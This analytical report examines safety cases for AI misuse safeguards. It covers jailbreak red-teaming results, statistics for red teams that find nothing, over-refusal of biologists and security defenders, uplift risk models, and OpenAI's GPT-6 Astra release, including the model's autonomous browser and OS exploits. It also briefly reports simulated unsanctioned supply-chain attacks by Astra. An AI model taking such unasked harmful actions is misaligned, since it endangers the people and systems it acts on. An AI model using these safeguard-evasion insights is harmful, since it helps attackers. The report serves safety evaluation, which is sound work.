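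Anthropic also tested whether a jailbreak helps people in practice. It divided 24 novices into three groups of eight and gave them up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire a virus. One group had the internet, one had a helpful-only model, and one had a safeguarded model with a working jailbreak. The helpful-only group did significantly better than both others, while the jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group. With eight people in each group, the trial could not rule out a modest benefit from the jailbreak. Still, the jailbroken model was much less useful than the helpful-only one, though Anthropic rightly warns against assuming that this would be true of other jailbreaks.

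The report overstates its results when it says that the helpful-only model scored "consistently much higher" than the jailbreaks in the public challenge. That is true of seven questions, but on the second question the jailbreaks averaged 4.8 points and the helpful-only model 4.4. The jailbreak average is somewhat higher because it includes only answers that passed, but the report should still have mentioned this exception.

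Anthropic withheld the threat model and its account of how the safeguards work when a partner company hosts the model. Such redactions make sense because the full document could help attackers. But while outside readers can follow the argument, they can't check whether the questions were the ones a weapon-maker would need to ask.

### What later classifiers changed

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of Anthropic's classifiers. They counted a flaw as high-risk if exploiting it produced passable answers to more than five of eight questions, and as universal if it produced them for all eight.

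| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

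The last system needs about one-fortieth of the computing power of the second, because the probe uses almost none and passes only about 5.5% of traffic on to the classifier. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%, compared with almost 24% for its first practical version.

The gain in robustness is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues call the last system the most robust they tested because testers found only one flaw in 198,000 attempts. If it were no more robust than the first system in the table, testers would still find one flaw or none in that many attempts about 12% of the time. If it were only as robust as the third, this would happen about half the time. The researchers also changed some of the questions and rewards over the course of the testing.

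The zero for the third system covers only the bounty. Experts working outside it did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools, though this is reported only in a footnote.

### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released a model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to selected organisations, with some safeguards lifted, as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers that covered cyberattack and most of biology and chemistry, whereas the earlier approach covered only a narrow set of weapons questions. When the classifiers detected such a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, so the safety case also has to show that the weaker model's answers are safe. Anthropic also began to keep all traffic for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests.

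A bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test before release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that an outsider claimed success within days of the launch and that Anthropic disputed the claim.

A third report had larger consequences. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users until the end of the month. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that the bypass only worked on requests within a "safety margin", which are probably harmless but which the classifiers block as a precaution. A new classifier blocked the technique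 more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted routine programming more often.

The dispute arose partly because there was no agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. It considers how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. For a safety case, this is more informative than a count of universal jailbreaks, because a narrow jailbreak that exposes a rare and dangerous ability may matter more than a broad one that only yields information that older models provide without a jailbreak.

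### What it means to find nothing

Suppose that red-teamers discover universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is e^(−rT). The 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so r = 3.0 / T

Sharma and colleagues' headline figure is over 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak. The upper bound on the rate is then 3/3,000, or one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 10,000 members of the public trying for an hour each would find ten universal jailbreaks on average, and if just one were posted online, anyone could use it.

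For Fable 5's 1,000 hours, the bound is about one per 330 hours. To show that the rate is below one per 100,000 hours, a developer would need 300,000 hours without a success, or about 150 people working full-time for a year.

These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be far lower. The formula also wrongly treats all hours as alike. Nobody completed Anthropic's public challenge in under 33 hours, so 10,000 people trying for an hour each might well find nothing. This also weakens the original result, because Sharma and colleagues' 183 active participants averaged about 26 hours each, even on the higher estimate of 4,720 hours in total. Many probably stopped before the point at which people succeeded in the later challenge.

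Counting how many people made a sustained attempt is more informative than counting total hours. If 60 red-teamers work for 50 hours each and all fail, the 95% upper bound on a similar person's chance of success is about 5%. Among 1,000 equally skilled and persistent attackers, up to 50 might succeed. A developer should therefore publish how the hours were distributed among red-teamers as well as the total.

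Experts broke Cunningham and colleagues' third system, which showed that no formula corrects for a red team that lacks the attackers' skills or tools. The AI Security Institute's first trends report found that every system the institute had tested could be bypassed in some way, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. It is sensible to start by assuming that a universal jailbreak exists. Anthropic accepts that it probably cannot prevent all universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them require enough time and resources that it can catch attackers before they use one widely. A safety case based on this approach needs evidence about detection and response as well as red-team hours.

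### The people whom safeguards wrongly refuse

A system that refused every request would defeat every jailbreak, so a red-team result means little without that system's refusal rate. The prototype that survived Sharma and colleagues' red team refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chat service. An improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but it covered only chemical weapons, and the researchers tested it with automated attacks instead of a new human red team. Quoting the prototype's robustness alongside the improved version's refusal rate would therefore combine results from two different systems.

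A low average refusal rate across all users can also hide a high rate for one group. Suppose that a classifier refuses 0.05% of all requests, and that one request in 1,000 comes from a working biologist. If all the refusals fall on biologists, the classifier refuses half of their requests.

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions, but they blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a revision in August cut these interruptions by about 85%, mainly for health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable 5 for their work. The problem is hard to fix partly because legitimate research can require the same work as misuse. Researchers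 who make a live vaccine, for instance, have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

Defenders of computer networks have a similar complaint. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block penetration testing, because a request from a hired tester can look the same as one from a criminal. As a precaution, they also block a large fraction of lower-risk security work. This reduces safety as well as convenience, because a flaw that a defender fails to find stays open to attackers. Better classifiers can reduce the conflict between blocking misuse and allowing legitimate work. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1, its successor to Fable 5, but reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

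To measure how much the safeguards hinder legitimate users, a developer can have specialists review a random sample of blocked requests and judge how many were harmless. It can also run harmless questions from each affected profession through the system and publish the results for each profession. Repeating the test after each update matters because patches can cause the system to refuse more harmless requests. When Anthropic retrained a classifier on new attacks for its 2025 report, the share of harmless graduate-level biology questions that the classifier blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

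Neither method counts the scientists who stopped asking. To account for them, the developer can survey former users and record how many people apply for trusted access and how many it turns down. It can also record how long applicants wait, because a laboratory that gets its exemption after six months has still lost six months of work.

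## Turning test results into an estimate of risk, with a worked example

A red team may find that it takes 50 hours to get past a model's safeguards, but the top-level claim of a safety case is about deaths or damage, so the developer still has to estimate how much harm that delay prevents. Clymer and colleagues propose doing this with an uplift model, a small set of equations that converts the time attackers lose to safeguards into expected harm per year.

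The equations treat time as the attacker's main resource. A novice works on an attack for a certain number of days and then either succeeds or gives up. Help from the AI makes those days more productive, while getting past the safeguards uses some of them up. A developer needs the equations only when the results aren't extreme. If getting an answer past the safeguards takes more time than the answer would save, for example, an expert can see without any arithmetic that the novice gains nothing.

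### The quantities and the equations

Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They define an attempt as more than two weeks of work towards large-scale harm by one route. They compare three situations: no AI ("none"), the AI without safeguards ("pre") and the AI with safeguards ("post").

| Quantity | Meaning | Where it comes from |
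|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Threat-model experts |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt, for example in deaths | Threat-model experts |
| T | Time a novice puts into an attempt, with f(t) giving how common each length is | Threat-model experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt of length t succeeds with no AI | Threat-model experts |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the unguarded AI | Experts, using capability tests |
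| Q | Harmful requests per day that a novice makes to the unguarded AI | Experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Total time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards | Red team |
| p_post(t) | Chance of success with the safeguarded AI | Calculated from p_pre, Q and E |

The expected harm per year in any of the three situations is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success over attempts of every length. Multiplying it by a gives the expected number of successes per year, and multiplying that by D gives the expected harm. The uplift is the difference the safeguarded AI makes:

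U = R(post) − R(none)

The paper's equation for R(none) contains a misprint, with p_pre where the definitions require p_none. Anyone who uses the equation as printed will subtract the risk of the unguarded AI from the risk of the guarded one and get a negative uplift for any safeguards that reduce risk.

The last equation brings in the red team's results:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose a novice makes three requests a day, so Q = 3. Without safeguards, 90 requests take 90/3 = 30 days. If it takes a third of a day to get each request past the safeguards, E(90) is another 30 days. The 90 requests now take 60 days, so the novice's chance of success after 60 days with safeguards equals the chance after 30 days without them.

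### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Novices make 10 attempts a year, and each success kills 1,000 people. Attempts last 30 days in 60% of cases, 90 days in 30% and 360 days in 10%.

| | Share of attempts | No AI | Unguarded AI | Safeguards double the time | Safeguards multiply the time by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, 30 days | 60% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0 |
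| Chance of success, 90 days | 30% | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Chance of success, 360 days | 10% | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| **Expected deaths per year** | | **13** | **410** | **172** | **15** |
| **Uplift** | | | **397** | **159** | **2** |

With only three lengths of attempt, the integral becomes a weighted sum. For no AI it gives

R(none) = 10 × 1,000 × (0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01) = 13

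If the safeguards double the time needed, attempts of 30, 90 and 360 days get as far as unobstructed attempts of 15, 45 and 180 days, so the fifth column gives p_pre at those lengths. If they multiply the time by ten, the equivalent lengths are 3, 9 and 36 days.

If the developer's limit were 100 extra deaths a year, the weaker safeguards would fail and the stronger ones would pass easily. Most of the remaining harm comes from the most patient attackers. With the weaker safeguards, the 360-day attempts make up a tenth of all attempts but cause 100 of the 172 deaths. Nobody has watched novices work on anything like this for a year, and the largest laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, so the developer has to extrapolate for the attempts that cause the most harm.

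### How easily the answer moves

Expected harm is proportional to both a, the number of attempts a year, and D, the number of deaths per success. If there are 100 attempts a year instead of 10, or 10,000 deaths per success instead of 1,000, the uplifts of 159 and 2 become 1,590 and 20. If either figure is ten times lower, the uplifts become 15.9 and 0.2. If the experts could be off by a factor of ten in either direction on both figures, the weaker safeguards might allow anywhere from 1.6 to 15,900 extra deaths a year with the same red-team results.

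The proportion of the uplift that the safeguards remove does not depend on a or D. It is 60% if they double the time and 99.5% if they multiply it by ten. A developer can therefore defend a claim about this proportion much more confidently than one about the number of deaths, but a risk threshold requires the number of deaths.

The example also assumes that every request takes the same effort to get past the safeguards. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker does nearly all of that work only once. If a novice loses seven days at the start, roughly as long as it took the people who completed Anthropic's public challenge, and no time after that, linear interpolation between the p_pre values already given yields about 370 expected deaths a year. That is only a tenth fewer than with no safeguards, though the developer could lower the number by patching the jailbreak in time.

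Using the average delay can also understate the risk. Suppose the safeguards double the time that half of all attackers need and multiply it by ten for the other half. Expected deaths are then midway between 172 and 15, or about 94. Putting the average delay, a factor of six, into the equations would give only about 38. The developer should instead run the calculation for each red-teamer's results and average the answers.

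The equations also need to keep p_post from falling below p_none. Otherwise, if the safeguards multiplied the time by twenty, the equations would give about 4 deaths a year, nine fewer than with no AI at all. A real attacker would stop using an AI that wasted so much time.

### Six assumptions and which way they err

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and say that some are false. As they stand, most of the assumptions understate the risk, but the paper argues that a developer can make each one conservative, so that any error overstates it.

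| Assumption | Likely error in the estimated risk |
|---|---|
| No novice succeeds in under two weeks | Too low, because quick attacks go uncounted |
| The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly | Too low if the AI encourages more people to try, too high if bans and police reports deter them |
| Attempts are independent | Too low if attackers learn from one another |
| The AI affects risk only by saving time | Too low if it also makes attacks deadlier, cheaper or harder to detect |
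| Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards | Too low if they get the best-guarded answers elsewhere |
| Novices make a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing from more | Too low if they can ask a month's questions in one afternoon |

Some of the testing arrangements offset these errors. For example, red-teamers may start with the easiest requests, while a real novice needs answers in a useful order. Assuming independence also matters less than it seems to, because average harm could stay the same even if one shared jailbreak made many attempts succeed in the same year. The worst year could then be far worse, however, so a developer whose threshold concerns the chance of a very bad year would need a different calculation.

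The assumption that the number of attempts stays fixed matters most when safeguards are strong. In the example, a tenfold delay leaves an uplift of only 2 deaths. If news of a capable AI doubled the number of people who tried, from 10 to 20 a year, expected deaths with the AI would rise from 15 to 30, and the uplift would be 30 − 13 = 17. Nearly all of that increase would come from people who were encouraged to try by the AI's release but got little help from it.

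A cautious developer would assume a high number of requests per day when setting the patching schedule and a low number in the equation for p_post. Clymer and colleagues recommend a high number to be cautious, which makes sense for patching because the red team then gets more use out of each jailbreak before the developer repairs it. In the equation, however, a higher Q lowers the estimated uplift. If a novice makes six requests a day instead of three, and each still takes a third of a day to get past the safeguards, the work takes three times as long instead of twice as long, and the estimated uplift falls from 159 to about 91.

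### The claims around the estimate

The risk estimate is only one part of the safety case. The tree below simplifies the one in Clymer and colleagues' paper and labels each piece of support by type. "Record" means a fact that a reviewer could check in the company's files.

```
CLAIM: The AI does not raise risk above threshold X.
|
+-- CLAIM: It could do so only by helping novices along
|   one known route.
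|      JUDGEMENT: experts' reading of the capability tests
|
+-- CLAIM: With safeguards and policies in place, the risk
|   from that route stays below X.
|   |
|   +-- CLAIM: The red-team test does not overstate the safeguards.
|   |      JUDGEMENT: the requests are what novices would ask
|   |      JUDGEMENT: novices can use only three answers a day
|   |      JUDGEMENT: the AI behaves the same in tests and in use
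|   |      RECORD: red-teamers' skills, pay and resources
|   |
|   +-- CLAIM: The time cost of a ban is not overstated.
|   |      MEASUREMENT: time a red team needs for a new account
|   |      JUDGEMENT: allowance for illegal methods
|   |
|   +-- CLAIM: The uplift model does not understate the risk.
|   |      JUDGEMENT: the six assumptions
|   |      JUDGEMENT: a, D, f(t), p_none, p_pre and Q
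|   |
|   +-- CLAIM: The estimate is below X, with time to react.
|          MEASUREMENT: evasion time E(r)
|          JUDGEMENT: how fast risk would rise if safeguards failed
|          PROMISE: correction within one month
|
+-- CLAIM: The safeguards will stay in place.
       PROMISE: company policy
       JUDGEMENT: no outsider is likely to remove them
```

Only the two evasion times are direct measurements of quantities the argument needs. Capability tests and trials also produce data, but experts have to convert the results, for example from a score on a biology test to a novice's chance of success after 90 days. For several of the judgements, the paper lists the evidence only as "expert assessment" and doesn't say how many experts the developer should ask or what to do when they disagree. A reviewer should ask for each expert's estimate, because an average of 10 attempts a year could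 come from ten experts who all said 10 or from nine who said 1 and one who said 91.

Clymer and colleagues describe their equations as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They think an uncertain model is generally better than none, but warn against relying on it when the conclusion depends on its details. Adding cautious assumptions does not solve this, because a developer who warns of danger from every release will impose needless burdens and may stop being believed.

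They also doubt that the method suits every threat. It works best when an attacker needs weeks of help, since the developer then has time to notice a new jailbreak and respond. They leave faster attacks as an open problem. An attacker might need only a few successful requests to steal data or write destructive software, so this limit affects cyberattacks more than biological attacks.

A threat that can be carried out in many ways is also hard to cover with one set of test requests. For malicious software, one proposal is to test tasks that are especially easy or especially close to innocent programming. If the red team cannot get help even with those, it probably cannot get help with the rest. The developer has to support this inference with evidence or expert opinion.

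### Later models for biological attacks

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, takes up the experts' side of the calculation. Righetti considers one threat, a lone attacker or very small group who engineers a virus to start an epidemic, and estimates six quantities:

- how many people there are of each type, such as laboratory biologists with PhDs or science graduates
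- what share of them could make the virus in a laboratory
- what share would be caught or stopped
- what share would try in a given year
- how often an attack would grow into an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

Righetti then supposes that an AI without safeguards lets an extra 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers plan the operation. The yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% interval for the higher figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 2,000 and 8,000.

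Righetti defines the laboratory ability by a trial result, so a developer can check it. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the upper end of a rough 95% interval for the AI group's advantage is 6 percentage points, below the 10-point threshold. The AI models of mid-2025 had therefore probably not reached this level, provided that eight weeks of work with a harmless virus fairly represents the real task. Righetti also assumes that the share of science graduates who would try doubles, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. Keeping *a* fixed leaves out this increase in the number of attackers.

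A survey gave similar figures. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports that the median of 46 experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Righetti also drew on a forecasting survey, and the reviewers could see the analysis when they made their own estimates. Experts can also misjudge what AI can already do. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most expected these abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but OpenAI's o3 had already reached one of them, in virology troubleshooting.

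### Later models for cyberattacks

For cyberattacks, the French nonprofit SaferAI has done the most detailed work. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each, the expected yearly damage is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

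They split the chance of success into the steps of an attack, such as getting into a network and moving through it. Experts then estimated each quantity for an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty on two hacking benchmarks. A Monte Carlo simulation drew thousands of sets of random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied the values in each set to produce a range for the total.

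Nine experts did this for one scenario, ransomware against a small firm. According to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, that took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so the team used language models in place of experts for the other eight scenarios. The experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers and the amount of damage than about the chances of success. In the uplift model, this means a and D are less certain than p(t), and the result is directly proportional to both a and D.

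In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised the estimated risk. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the risk appeared to fall. Murray and colleagues suspect that this fall came partly from the language models' estimates, which had narrower ranges than the baseline estimates. Leaving out rare, enormous losses lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and a safety case should not cite a fall in risk produced this way.

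*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adds a multiplier for how an AI is released. The multiplier is 1 for public access through a programming interface, lower for restricted access, and can be higher for downloadable parameters. For an AI as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, the paper estimates that public access would add about $68 billion in cyber damage a year. Reducing that to below $1 billion, a figure taken from Californian law, would require a multiplier of about 0.015.

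Red-team evidence should be used to estimate the multiplier. In the worked example, safeguards that double an attacker's time leave 40% of the uplift, and safeguards that multiply it by ten leave 0.5%. If those invented figures applied to cyberattacks, a target of 1.5% would require close to a tenfold delay. Anterola and colleagues did not measure their multipliers, and they present the 1.5% as a target for auditors to test. Their comparison with the law is also loose, because the law's $1 billion refers to a single incident, while nearly three-quarters of their $68 billion comes from large numbers of phishing attacks and other common crimes. For biology, they judged the evidence too limited to give a number.

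Attackers can also switch to another company's AI, which the uplift model does not account for. If a rival's unguarded AI were just as helpful as the one in the example, expected deaths would stay at 410 a year however good this developer's safeguards were. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which measures the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each AI model and type of threat, reports that some defences are strong while others fall quickly and cheaply.

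### Adding up the parts or asking for the total

One commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* doubted that these calculations improve on asking experts directly how much damage an AI will do. The commenter argued that attacks multiply when they become profitable, and that victims spend more on defence as their losses grow. An expert estimating the total damage can take both into account, whereas SaferAI's equations treat the quantities as independent and the defences as fixed.

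SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts who estimate only the total may each have a different scenario in mind. It also acknowledged that multiplying the answers might cancel any accuracy gained from the narrow questions, and that it had not yet checked its figures against real incidents.

The breakdown is useful in a safety case even if it is no more accurate, because a reviewer can dispute its parts. The history of nuclear power supports this. The first probabilistic study of American reactors, in 1975, drew heavy criticism, and the regulator withdrew its support for some of the findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor failures were a major source of danger, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with failures of that kind.

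The commenter is right, though, that experts who agree on every part but disagree on the total must disagree about the equations. A developer can check for this by asking experts to estimate both the parts and the total. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, did this for malicious software that spreads by itself and destroys data. They asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the most powerful kind of exploit within three months. Multiplying the parts gave an increase in damage of roughly $1–10 billion a year. When respondents estimated the total directly, their medians were two to five times higher, in the tens of billions.

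The two results differ partly because the equations count only the first major worm, while the direct question covered every worm in the year. A developer who compared the lower figure with an annual limit would leave out any later attacks. Halstead and Righetti had only 17 to 21 respondents in each round and recommend treating the figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. The respondents expected safeguards mainly to reduce the risk from less skilled attackers, so a developer should estimate E(r) separately for each class of attacker in the threat model.

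## A release decision examined: GPT-6 Astra and cyberattack

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it published most of the parts of a safety case, except for an estimate of expected harm. It had rated Astra at its Critical level for cyberattack, higher than any of its earlier models, so its argument for release had to rest on safeguards rather than on Astra being unable to help an attacker. Astra's system card includes a public summary of this argument, based on a longer internal document called the Safeguards Report. OpenAI did not present the summary as a safety case, but readers can still examine its claims and judge whether the evidence is enough to support them.

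### From first warning to release

The decision took about four weeks. On 6 August, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company tightened security around the model, began to monitor everything Astra did as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release. The US government was still working out how it would review models.

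In its framework, OpenAI promises to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, it stopped only some of the work, and on the 28th it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. That is consistent with the promise if the new security requirements count as adequate safeguards.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient for release, but said in the same post that a new wave of red-teaming was still under way. Two days later, it released the model and reported in the system card that it had carried out new rounds of automated red-teaming. A reviewer should ask which results could still have changed the decision at that point. OpenAI gave access first to a limited set of organisations and within days to paying ChatGPT users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces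 the benchmarks* (2026).

### The argument in outline

OpenAI considered two routes to severe cyber harm: people misusing Astra, and Astra taking harmful actions that nobody asked for. The second route needs a different kind of safety case. It is a real concern, since AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found more such behaviour than in earlier OpenAI models. The misuse argument, redrawn as a tree, looks roughly like this:

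```
CLAIM: Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of
severe harm from people who misuse it for cyberattack.
|
|  STRATEGY: consider three catastrophes
|    - an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software
|    - disruption of industrial controls or other infrastructure
|    - a multibillion-dollar break-in to international finance
|
+-- CLAIM: Astra refuses to help with attacks.
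|      EVIDENCE: refusal and jailbreak tests on the model alone
|
+-- CLAIM: When Astra does not refuse, monitors block the answer.
|      EVIDENCE: monitor tests; red-teaming of the whole system
|
+-- CLAIM: OpenAI finds and stops people who keep trying.
|      EVIDENCE: description of account reviews and bans
|
+-- CLAIM: Only vetted defenders get the more sensitive abilities.
|      EVIDENCE: tasks completed with and without vetted access;
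|      description of identity checks
|
+-- CLAIM: Attackers cannot steal the model.
       EVIDENCE: description of security controls
```

For each catastrophe, OpenAI asked whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs. It considered both well-funded and smaller groups, and the possibility that attackers would split a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts.

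The three catastrophes are all single large events. Many small attacks, such as phishing, could add up to severe harm without resembling any of them.

The monitors work in two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity or biology and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which blocks high-risk answers. In higher-risk uses, another set of classifiers monitors Astra's internal activity as it writes. If the activity suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer until a separate check clears or blocks it. Astra also applies stricter refusals to accounts that look risky, declining most security work that could serve either attack or defence.

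OpenAI reports test results for the refusals and the monitors. For account bans, identity checks and protection against theft, it describes the measures but not how well they work. These are serious gaps, especially for theft, because a model that can break into well-protected systems is an obvious target for a state. Bans can also be difficult to apply when another company builds a product on Astra. If that company does not send OpenAI an identifier for each of its users, OpenAI will find it harder to single out the attacker.

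### What Astra can do without safeguards

The most striking evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. Astra had the source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas.

After 29 hours, Astra had found several unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer. The experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra adapted the attack to that version in another 12 hours. Astra took less than 12 hours to find new flaws in the operating system and turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's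 maintainers and withheld the product names.

OpenAI also considered the limits of its benchmarks. On a set of recently disclosed flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, which Astra could not have seen in training, its success rate was 31.5%, compared with 5.5% for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol. Astra's rate was much lower than its perfect score on the older version of the benchmark, although the two scores use different definitions of success.

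*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, provides an outside check. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware, without planting flaws or setting a route to follow. Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
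| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its protections in place. In one case, Astra ran its own code inside a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, which a real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape. Irregular still concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

The Critical level requires either exploits for many hardened systems or new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI's published successes against hardened products involve one browser and one operating system, and Irregular found none, so the evidence for "many" is weaker than the rating suggests. But in a safeguard argument, overrating a model's abilities is safer than underrating them. The forum post *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, which was sceptical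 of some of OpenAI's claims about alignment, mostly accepted the rating.

In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) added evidence on whole attacks. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest that AISI has built. It has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier network, and nobody deliberately left a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 completed runs give a 95% lower bound of about 76% on its success rate, though only for this network.

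Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. It also lists three limits on the result: AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might notice the intruder and shut it out, and a member of the public would first have to get past the safeguards.

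The result therefore supports OpenAI's high rating of Astra's abilities, but it is not evidence that the safeguards fail. It does show how much depends on them, because an attacker who gets the model's full abilities through a jailbreak may no longer need a skilled team to break into a company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

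### How well the cyber safeguards held

In its headline test, OpenAI sent Astra a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks written by other AI models. Astra refused 91.5% of them (95% interval 88.4% to 94.4%), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The test covers only the model's own refusals, not the monitors.

The comparison is biased in Astra's favour because OpenAI designed the prompts to get past its earlier models. However, half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so Astra's resistance extended beyond the attacks it saw in training. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapted during the conversation.

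Astra did worst on cyberattack among the five categories in this test. In the two biological categories, it refused 97.3% and 98.2% of the jailbreaks. Its refusals are therefore weakest in the area where OpenAI rates it most dangerous. If each cyber attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 59% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and the monitors would stop some of those that got past the refusals, but the calculation shows why a safety case cannot rely on refusals alone.

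The improvement is also less clear outside jailbreak tests. OpenAI scores responses from 0 (clearly forbidden) to 1 (safe). On cyber conversations drawn from real chat use, Astra averaged 0.970, slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.983. On the more realistic of two sets of agent tasks, Astra scored higher than Sol, 0.997 to 0.985.

OpenAI's red-teaming of the whole system is better evidence, because it includes the monitors and measures whether an attacker gets a working exploit. None of the previously reported cyber jailbreaks produced a successful exploit on OpenAI's benchmark, and neither did systematic variations on known attacks. Searches for new techniques did find jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits. OpenAI added protections against these and says it continues to test them.

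One part of this automated search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computation by the model under attack. To judge how hard the jailbreaks were to find, a reader also needs to know how many the search found, since ten would mean about 20,000 GPU-hours each and 1,000 would mean about 200. OpenAI's attackers could read Astra's private reasoning and the internal rules for the safeguards, so an outsider would probably have to work harder to find the same weaknesses.

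OpenAI also hired four private red-teaming firms. The firms could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, which ordinary users cannot. OpenAI judged a jailbreak's severity by how much forbidden help it allowed and how much of Astra's ability remained. None of the firms found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.
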